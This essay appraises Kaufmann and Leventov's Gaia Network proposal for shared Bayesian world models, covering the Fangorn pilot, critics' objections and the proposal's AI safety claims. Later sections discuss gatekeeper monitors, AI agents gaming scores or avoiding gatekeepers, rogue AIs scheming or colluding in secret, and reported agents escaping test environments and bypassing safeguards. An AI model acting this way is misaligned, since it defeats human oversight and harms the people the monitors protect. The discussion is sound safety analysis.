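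Most people would use the network through decision engines, programs that query it to compare the likely results of different actions. In the primer, the manager of a 30,000-hectare farm is considering regenerative farming. The farm's software simulates combinations of seeds, products and practices, and estimates the next harvest, the risk of crop failure and the long-term effects on soil and herbicide resistance. A food company could query its suppliers' nodes to compare investments against drought, and a foundation could use the credit records to award prizes for research. All of these users would depend on the weights behind the answers. For example, the software might tell a farm manager who has never planted the new maize to expect a gain of 11 or 10.2, depending on which node it queried.

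### Would it converge on the truth?

Kaufmann and Leventov give what they call a heuristic argument that the network would become more accurate and withstand attempts to corrupt it. The argument has two halves that are meant to support each other.

Kaufmann and Leventov argue that if nodes can filter out bad contributions, ordinary Bayesian updating will correct the remaining errors. Each node starts from the network's current estimates, updates them on new observations and passes on the results. They also argue that a network which already contains a lot of truth can filter out bad contributions with little effort. Because the records are append-only, a false study adds noise without erasing anything, and nodes can go back through old material and lower the weight of bad sources. As the network improves, they expect more people to find it worth using and contributing to. They compare this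 process to open-source software and the immune system, and argue that exposure to more kinds of error would make the network more robust.

We can test this by adding a false study to the maize example. It reports a gain of 50, with the same standard deviation of 4 as the two sound studies. The table's last column gives the surprise of the geneticist's own result of 19.5 under each pool.

| Studies in the pool | Weights | Pooled gain | Surprise (nats) |
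|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound studies | 0.5 each | 11 | 3.97 |
| Two sound, one false | Equal | 24 | 2.93 |
| Two sound, one false | 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 | 12.6 | 3.49 |
| Two sound, eight copies of the false one | Equal | 42.2 | 12.83 |

The false study distorts the pooled estimate a little at a weight of 0.04 and a lot at equal weight. Eight copies of it almost determine the estimate, even though both sound studies are still on record. Keeping the sound studies on record is therefore not enough, because users see the pooled estimate.

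Simple averaging makes this worse by hiding the disagreement. Every pool in the table has a standard deviation of 4 because all the studies do. The pool with a mean of 24 therefore looks as certain as the one with a mean of 11, although 24 is at least three standard deviations from the mean of every study in that pool. A mixture, which keeps the separate peaks, would have a standard deviation of about 19, so users could at least see that something was wrong. Kaufmann's definition allows other ways of combining studies, and the network would need one.

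The geneticist's data provide some protection. The pool with eight copies makes the trial's result far more surprising, so the geneticist's node would give those copies negative credit. But a single false study at equal weight would earn 1.04 nats, because the trial happened to come out higher than the sound studies and the false study makes that result less surprising. Free energy reduction measures how well a contribution fits the receiving node's data, and an invented result can fit by luck. The farm manager has no maize data to check an invented result against.

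The result therefore depends on the trust models, the methods nodes use to set their weights. The weights of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 look sensible only because we already know which study is false. If the study reporting 50 were honest and the other two shared a faulty method, the same weights would give the correct result almost no influence. A trust model needs information from outside the pool to tell these cases apart. Kaufmann and Leventov treat trust models as "just more models" on the network, so people can try to corrupt them too. A beauty contest counts the credit nodes give one another, so the owner of eight fake nodes could manipulate it by having them credit one another.

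In a reply under the LessWrong version of the primer, a co-author acknowledged that mechanisms for modelling trust and detecting collusion did not yet exist, and called their development "a research bet". The 2023 post also leaves open whether nodes can assign credit properly only by passing messages to one another.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks, because programmers can run code and see it fail, but the maize data are private. The whitepaper describes a signed record of each model and its results, which auditors could check by sampling or with zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its data). These checks would catch calculation errors but not invented harvest data.

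Honest modellers can also build models that no evidence can correct. Suppose one of them assumes that no genetic change can raise yields by more than 15, and so gives every higher gain a probability of zero. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times anything is zero, so the probability of a gain of 19.5 would stay at zero however many good harvests followed. Kaufmann and Leventov point out that modellers often make this mistake without noticing, by choosing too rigid a model structure. They want the network to compare whole models, so that nodes can abandon a bad one. But someone would then have to fit a better model to the original data, which only the owner has.

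### The Fangorn prototype

Digital Gaia built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023 to assess farming and conservation projects. Its main partner was Savimbo, an organisation that manages several community-led agroecology projects in Colombia. Each node focused on one plot of land. It selected a model and data sources, estimated the model's parameters, predicted the future state of the land and, where the model allowed, recommended ways to improve it. It then shared its estimates with other nodes.

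The team used ChatGPT with GPT-4 to turn expert advice, scientific literature and field reports into a hierarchical model in code. The model combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data to produce a versioned assessment of each project's past and expected performance. Investors, donors and buyers of environmental credits could use it to decide which projects to fund.

Kaufmann says the pilot confirmed the first two steps of his adoption plan, in which farmers benefit immediately from models based on existing research and their results then improve the shared estimates for later users. He adds that it worked so well that the users "keep ringing us back" to ask for a finished product. He and Leventov say there wasn't one because they lacked funding. These are the builders' own reports, and the post gives no figures on the number of farms, the accuracy of the forecasts, or the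 effect of the recommendations on the land.

The prototype shows that a small team could connect local models and have them share estimates, but it did not test the parts that matter most for the convergence argument. Kaufmann says that Digital Gaia never fully implemented or validated the trust models or the economic system based on free energy. According to the 2023 post, using free energy to set prices would also require further work on fungibility, meaning whether one unit of credit can stand in for another. Kaufmann considers neither part crucial for a small, controlled pilot, which is reasonable. But projects that report their own results and earn money when those results look good have a motive to exaggerate, so a larger version of this use would need working trust models from the start.

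### Byrnes asks for a concrete user

Steven Byrnes, who had argued with Leventov about the Free Energy Principle earlier that year, found the 2023 post very confusing and asked for examples. Leventov suggested agents that recommend reading, manage someone's spending, or decide when to store or use electricity. Byrnes asked what the network would add, since people could already build all of these without it.

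Leventov admitted that joining a nearly empty network would bring little or no advantage. He preferred to let start-ups build such products independently, and to introduce a shared protocol once they were large enough to gain from exchanging information. The protocol would save them from negotiating separately with each partner. Byrnes replied that the pitch needed a specific person who runs into a specific cost that the network removes. He had tried to read everything they linked to and couldn't come up with "even one made-up anecdote like that".

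Kaufmann answered with the example of Digital Gaia's own customers, farmers and conservation groups who struggle to prove their results to donors and buyers of carbon credits. He said existing products are closed, so a buyer can't check why the software assumed that a hectare had captured a certain amount of carbon, or why it recommended soybeans over maize. Leventov imagined a start-up with a nutrition app that wants to sell anonymised user data to hedge funds that trade shares in food companies. The start-up has to negotiate with each fund separately and has no principled way to set a price. The network would find the buyers and pay a fair price. He noted that this sounded just like the existing service Numerai Signals, but said the Gaia Network would cover more than the stock market.

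Kaufmann's answer is better because it describes a problem that real people have. But his first users gain a model that others can inspect, which an ordinary open-source program could give them. The network becomes useful only when one farm's results improve another's forecasts. Leventov's example depends on automatic pricing, the part of the design that Digital Gaia had not built.

### What has happened since 2024?

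Kaufmann and Leventov ended the 2023 post by promising a complete paper, an engineering roadmap and a research roadmap. As of December 2026, they don't appear to have published any of these, and there is no sign of a production system. In January 2024, Kaufmann wrote that the network could be built with existing technology and that a growing Gaia Consortium was already working on it. He added in a footnote that it was not yet running on a large scale. He also listed a fuller version of Fangorn as "coming soon".

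The clearest later result is a simulation of self-driving cars. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) simulated 24 cars on a highway, 12 of which were background traffic. The other 12 started with an aggressive driving style, and either four or all of them had a "gatekeeper", a program that could switch the car to a defensive style. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures to estimate the risk, averaged its estimate with those of nearby gatekeepers, and switched styles if the average crossed a threshold.

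Over 1,200 runs, the cars scored better with 12 gatekeepers than with either driving style alone, on a measure that combined speed, crashes and safe distances. For the first half of each run, they crashed about as rarely as cars that always drove defensively, but later they crashed more often.

This is evidence that shared forecasts can make simulated traffic safer, but the experiment was not much of a test of the Gaia Network, because the cars did not pool parameters from separate studies or assign credit for them. It didn't really test free energy either. The gatekeepers could observe the whole environment, so Walters and colleagues dropped the terms for uncertainty, and they acknowledge that this left an ordinary calculation of expected utility. They cite only the 2023 post and the primer for the Gaia protocol.

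Two of the paper's four authors, including Walters, belong to Gaia Lab, a research group with a similar aim. Its entry on a German research wiki, ErUM-Data-Hub's *Gaia Lab* (2025), describes a planned global network of world models. As of July 2025, the group wrote that it "will establish" a protocol for models to communicate with each other.

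## What would the network do for AI safety and governance?

In February 2023, before the Gaia Network was publicly proposed, Leventov argued in *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* that AI safety researchers should deliberately design civilisational intelligence rather than accept whatever arrangement technology, markets and politics produce. Civilisational intelligence is his term for the highest level of collective intelligence, which people, institutions and AI systems form together. He thinks it is misguided, and possibly dangerous, to work on an alignment method without some idea of the civilisation that the aligned system will belong to.

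Leventov sketches four possible architectures. In the first, a central superintelligence runs everything on Earth, and some special process keeps it in line with human wishes. In the second, people and many autonomous AIs govern themselves through collective mechanisms. In the third, large separate components, none very intelligent alone, form a superintelligence when they interact. The fourth is a hybrid, such as Davidad's Open Agency Architecture (OAA). He would compare them on how reliably they stay aligned with people, whether their values can still change, how well they resist parasites and outside shocks, and whether they remain stable while AI systems improve themselves. He would also ask how to reach each design, since a good one may be politically impossible or dangerous to introduce.

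Leventov didn't choose between the options. *Gaia Network*, published ten months later, comes close to choosing one, but he and Kaufmann expect the network to grow through competition, incentives and standards, and they reject a massive top-down effort. That sounds much like the evolution he had warned against. The two positions are compatible if people design the protocol and let the models evolve, but then they have to get the protocol's rules right before anyone knows what the network will contain.

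### Small loops instead of one large proof

Davidad wants an AI system that gets humanity through the most dangerous period without causing a catastrophe itself. He doesn't require it to share all human values. People would use OAA's formal world model to negotiate which outcomes to rule out. Developers would then train an AI inside the model and prove that its plans avoid those outcomes before anyone carried them out.

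Kaufmann and Leventov accept this aim but would connect modelling to action differently. In OAA, building the world model is far removed from carrying out plans. In the Gaia Network, one node does both for its own target, such as a farm, and then observes the result. They argue that many small loops of this kind are harder to fool than one loop for the whole civilisation, because the nodes keep testing every model against what actually happens.

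They also think their version fits existing institutions. A financial regulator, for example, can already tell banks to change how they model risk, and the banks then carry on with their work. They say they can't tell who would be legally responsible under OAA for the policies that carry out the top-level plan, or whether the result would be a planned economy. Leventov's January 2024 essay on institutional economics also supports their approach, because if a society's past limits which institutions can become established, a plan that extends existing ones has an advantage.

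Frequent testing helps most with frequent events, though. A farm's node can learn from a harvest every season, but the catastrophes that worry Davidad, such as engineered pandemics, provide no such series of events. For these, the network would have to rely on models that nobody had tested directly, as OAA would.

The other big change is that Gaia requires much less formality at the start. Kaufmann and Leventov would even relax the requirement of approximate Bayesian inference. They would add stricter mathematics as it matures, such as infra-Bayesianism, which Davidad favours for reasoning about risk. Infra-Bayesianism replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, so a checker can judge a plan by how it does under the worst distribution in the set.

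A plan can pass when its risk is averaged across models but fail when it is judged by the worst case. Suppose one model, with a weight of 0.9, gives a 0.1% chance of disaster, and another, with a weight of 0.1, gives a 5% chance. The weighted average is 0.59%, which is below a limit of 1%, but the worst-case estimate of 5% is above it.

A proof also covers every case the model allows, whereas a simulation covers only the cases that come up when it is run. In the driving experiment by Walters and colleagues, each gatekeeper simulated 128 futures at a time. If a disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each future, all 128 would miss it about 88% of the time. This mattered little in the experiment because the researchers set up the traffic so that crashes weren't very rare. It would matter a lot if a capable AI were searching for plans that looked safe to a gatekeeper.

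Kaufmann and Leventov answer that formal guarantees based on oversimplified models create false certainty. A proof is indeed only as reliable as the model behind it, but Gaia's models can be oversimplified too, so giving up the proof doesn't remove that problem. They argue more convincingly that an informal network working before rogue AIs became an existential danger would be more useful than an unfinished formal one, and they doubt that anyone would finish OAA by then.

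Davidad took his approach to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he launched the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at £59 million and describes work on languages for world models, safety specifications and proofs that computers can check. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped the selection process for the programme's second technical area and was widening the first into a toolkit for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the rapid advance of frontier AI as the reason for these changes and says the programme will demonstrate the tools in cybersecurity. Davidad is now a technical advisor.

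Formal verification is therefore getting substantial funding, but for smaller targets than a model of the world. A program's code determines what the program does, but nobody has an equally complete description of an economy. ARIA's decision to narrow the problem gives some support to Kaufmann and Leventov's doubts about building OAA in one go. It doesn't support their alternative, which is to postpone the proofs while still tackling the broad problem, because ARIA has kept the proofs.

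### Could the network check what other AIs do?

The first safety role Kaufmann and Leventov claim for the network comes from a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His "AI scientist", also known as Scientist AI, would be a probabilistic model of the world used to evaluate the high-stakes actions of other AI systems. The evaluation would have to allow for what the model might be missing, so that an action wouldn't be approved just because the model left out the danger. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

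The primer argues that the Gaia Network could do this job without a single giant model. Suppose an AI system wants to release a new soil bacterium that feeds crops. A decision engine would query the nodes for nearby soils, rivers and farms, simulate what happens with and without the release, and average over the models' uncertainty. It would then compare the results with the preferences and safety limits of everyone affected. Users would already have entered these to get advice on their own decisions, so AI safety would be a "fringe benefit" of ordinary use.

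However, ordinary use of the network would produce knowledge about ordinary decisions. A farm manager has good reason to record what risk of crop failure is acceptable, but no reason to record views on an AI copying itself to another country's servers. The network would also have the fewest studies of untried actions, which are often the ones that most need checking.

Walters and colleagues add two ideas to the gatekeeper design. They hide the true preferences of the people affected from the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to learn to game its score. They also reconsider the value of information, which active inference counts in a plan's favour. A gatekeeper can count it against the plan instead:

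risk = expected loss ± (information term) / β

Here β sets how much the loss matters compared with the information. Suppose β is 1 and a familiar pesticide and an untried one both have an expected loss of 1.0, but the untried one would provide 0.3 nats of information. A research laboratory might subtract the information, giving the untried pesticide a score of 0.7. A safety regulator might add it, giving a score of 1.3. With a limit of 1.1, the laboratory would approve the untried pesticide and the regulator would block it.

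Walters and colleagues recommend adding the term where unexpected behaviour is dangerous. This is sensible, but it treats the curiosity built into active inference as a danger in the setting where Leventov most wants to use the theory. Their experiment can't show how well either version works, because they left out the information term.

The experiment does offer some hope that partial adoption would help. There were slightly fewer crashes when only four of the twelve cars under study had gatekeepers than when none did. But those cars could not refuse a gatekeeper, and an AI agent with something to hide would have a reason to avoid one.

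### Would transparency stop a rogue AI?

Kaufmann and Leventov's second safety claim concerns such agents. They argue that a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources or scheme in secret if much of the economy ran through the network. Leventov gave Steven Byrnes the same reason for wanting a shared protocol.

However, the network would reveal much less than this suggests. The data would stay private, and an AI that was quietly buying computing time wouldn't have to publish a model of its purchases. To catch it, the network would need records of transactions, which would make it far more intrusive and give businesses a reason not to join. The protection would also be weakest at first, when most economic activity was still outside the network.

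The claim also depends on agents not colluding. *Gaia Network* lists "built-in anti-collusion mechanisms" among the protections against rogue AI, but its appendix describes developing concrete mechanisms as an open research task. Kaufmann and Leventov concede that Gaia agents could in theory collude against humanity, and say that OAA has the same problem. They believe that good design could rule out collusion with very high certainty, and point to six principles from the AI researcher Eric Drexler. But they also want researchers to formalise those principles and prove theorems about them, so the evidence does not yet justify their confidence.

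Kaufmann and Leventov identify one risk that is worse for Gaia than for OAA. An open market rewards whoever builds the most useful agents, and more general agents are often more useful, so the market would push Gaia agents towards artificial general intelligence. General agents might defeat the safeguards against collusion. Kaufmann and Leventov leave open whether to admit general agents at all.

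*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The designers of a network that anyone can join would have to assume that some participants could do the same.

### Covarrubias asks who would join

Agustín Covarrubias, who spent about two hours on the 2023 post and the primer, told Leventov that he was "deeply skeptical". He said the proposal would change how scientists plan, fund and publish their work, and would require businesses and individuals to make decisions with a complicated new system, all before dangerous AI arrived. He said most scientists barely know Bayesian methods, and asked why they would rebuild their work around them for a network that offers little at first. The proposal reminded him of cryptocurrency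 projects that promise to transform society but have no workable plan to do it.

Leventov agreed that overall success and adoption by human developers and decision-makers were both unlikely. He also said the network wasn't feasible without AI tools that could do most of the work. His position is much more cautious than the primer's, in which the network needs only some cheap work on infrastructure and modelling tools, plus ordinary economic incentives. Leventov told Covarrubias that Kaufmann, the primer's main author, made bolder claims than he did.

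His main defence was that OAA is even harder. He estimated that it would need AI to automate at least 99% of the technical work of translating current science into infra-Bayesian terms. Covarrubias agreed that he was more sceptical of OAA than of the network, but this makes the network only the more likely of two unlikely plans.

Leventov argued that the network's first users would be the hardest to convince and that later ones would be far easier to recruit. Early users could still benefit from better models before there was a network to join. He expected that once enough AI agents used explicit models of the world, sharing those models would be so valuable that something like Gaia would emerge almost by default. Covarrubias thought this relied on many hidden premises and wanted to see a convincing working product.

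Covarrubias also asked why AI companies would accept such a system. Leventov didn't know. He suggested that they might become convinced it was safe, or that economic pressure might force them to accept it. He added that one could ask the same question of any AI safety plan. That is true, but refusal would hurt Gaia more than some other plans, because its transparency argument needs most of the economy to take part, whereas a company can make its own model safer without its rivals' help. Leventov also can't count on governments to compel the companies yet. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers to obtain access to AI models among the gaps in British regulation.

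The AI agents of 2026 supply much of the labour that Leventov said was missing. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Such an agent could write the maize model, link its parameters to the shared vocabulary and translate between studies. Scientists could then publish a node without learning Bayesian statistics, although someone would still have to check the agent's assumptions.

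But making models easier to build doesn't give anyone a reason to share results, and it may weaken the reason they had. The network was appealing partly because it would save a geneticist from searching thousands of papers by hand, and an AI agent can now do much of that search privately. Such agents can also produce convincing false studies, which makes the missing trust models more urgent. The network would still offer new results that aren't in any paper, so its best chance is probably in fields where the most useful data are never published in a journal.

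### Regulating AI without creating a monopoly

Leventov's writing on governance begins with a more direct way to limit what any one AI can do. In *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma* (November 2023), he suggests that most people who object to AI regulation can accept a ban on AI helping with bioweapons. They worry that strict licensing will leave AI under the control of a few companies and subject to whatever political or ethical bias those companies build in.

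Leventov proposes dividing knowledge among separate services, each covering one field, such as virology or rocketry. Regulators would license the services and require their developers to erase dangerous knowledge or restrict it to users with security clearance, and antitrust agencies would keep the services under different owners. "Glue AIs", such as language models, would solve problems by calling on these services. Anyone could build a glue AI, as long as it had no deep specialist knowledge of its own. Drexler makes a similar proposal in *The Open Agency Model*, which recommends open agencies instead of a single opaque agent for important tasks.

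The division is much harder to maintain now that general models do advanced mathematics and software engineering themselves. Regulators would have to make the most popular AI systems noticeably less capable. Leventov also concedes that the plan needs "a lot of nasty compute surveillance", perhaps including chips that block unapproved models. A commenter asked how anyone could enforce this worldwide. Leventov himself later asked Covarrubias how such controls would work once anyone could train a dangerous AI on a $1,000 chip, a question that Leventov's November proposal leaves unanswered.

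In October 2024, Leventov turned from restricting AI to choosing which capabilities to encourage. He argued that AI helps people create and test all kinds of ideas, including laws and business methods, and that some of these succeed by exploiting flaws in society at other people's expense. For example, a pesticide company might learn to raise yields without learning how its products affect the river. He reasoned that in a sustainable civilisation, the company would have to connect its knowledge with knowledge about everyone affected, including animals. No company could track them all individually, so it would need hierarchical networks such as Gaia.

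He therefore favours techniques that connect knowledge, such as prediction markets, interpretability research and federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data. He expects automated web browsing and image generation mostly to speed up current harmful trends. He can't say whether language models or planning abilities, the capabilities that matter most, do more good than harm on this measure. He also admits that a worldwide surveillance state could be thoroughly connected without caring about anyone's welfare. He still thinks gradual connection is one of the few practical ways to make businesses care about more people, though he says he isn't at all sure of his conclusions.

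### Work, status and personal agents

*The two-tiered society* (May 2024) is about what happens to people whose work AI replaces. Leventov was responding to an interview with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who warned that the gains from AI might go mainly to highly skilled workers and owners of capital. Leventov found this realistic and thought income support wouldn't be enough. He argued that a peasant in a feudal society at least had a recognised role, while someone living on a basic income might lose even the roles of providing for their children and teaching them.

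Leventov supported Acemoglu's proposals, which include taxes that favour employment, a stronger voice for workers and subsidies for AI that complements human skills. A commenter replied that people fear unemployment because they fear poverty, and would find meaning in friends and hobbies if they had enough money. Leventov answered that redistribution within the United States would only create a new division between Americans and everyone else, which is a strong objection to national schemes. He also said many people who lose competitions for status become depressed or turn to drugs. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that unemployment would have the same effect if nearly everyone were out of work. He acknowledged he knew of no complete alternative to a two-tiered society.

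In a June 2025 post on personal agents, Leventov argues that new institutions such as Gaia will remain prototypes unless individuals have AI agents that can take part in them. He expects large companies to offer agents that book holidays, but not ones that represent their users in a political assembly, because those would be risky for the companies and earn them nothing. He would rather people ran open-source agents that they controlled themselves.

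For about 20 years, enthusiasts have urged people to host their own email and calendars, but few bothered because they gained little in daily life. Leventov has learned from that failure, and argues that personal agents could be cheaper and more useful than commercial ones. He estimates that most people would pay well below $10 a month, compared with the usual $20 for a single subscription. One shared memory could serve all of a person's agents, but a thief who got into it would have everything stored there. He thinks the most likely danger is that people will install agents containing malware, so he proposes a public directory of agents that AI tools would scan continuously.

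*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues similarly for agents that answer to their users, but calls for more from governments: public access to computing power and capable models, common standards, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Leventov relies more on convenience and low prices, which won't help if a platform blocks outside agents.

Jan Kulveit raises a deeper problem in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if a company's AIs are no more capable than an individual's, they can share information and pursue one strategy, while millions of personal agents serve people who want different things. Individuals could therefore lose influence even as their own tools improve. Leventov would presumably reply that this is why agents and institutions have to develop together. But then personal agents would depend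 on a network like Gaia, which depends on people having such agents.

His plan also assumes that people can get agents to do what they want. In June 2025 he expected people who couldn't program to be able to rely on coding agents to customise their software by the end of that year. In an undated comment, Leventov argues that coding agents such as Claude Code are "hobbled by alignment, not capability". They can work for a long time without getting lost, he writes, but they don't go in the direction he wants, because much of his taste in software is hard to put into words.

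Changing a reminder is much easier than designing a large program, so both views can be right. But representing someone in a political assembly is closer to designing a program, since people often can't state their political priorities in advance either. Leventov expects better alignment of this sort to make agents far more useful in engineering, research and business, as training on human feedback did for chatbots. If so, companies have a strong commercial reason to work on it, but better alignment will also put more capable agents into wide use before anyone has built the network he wants to check them.
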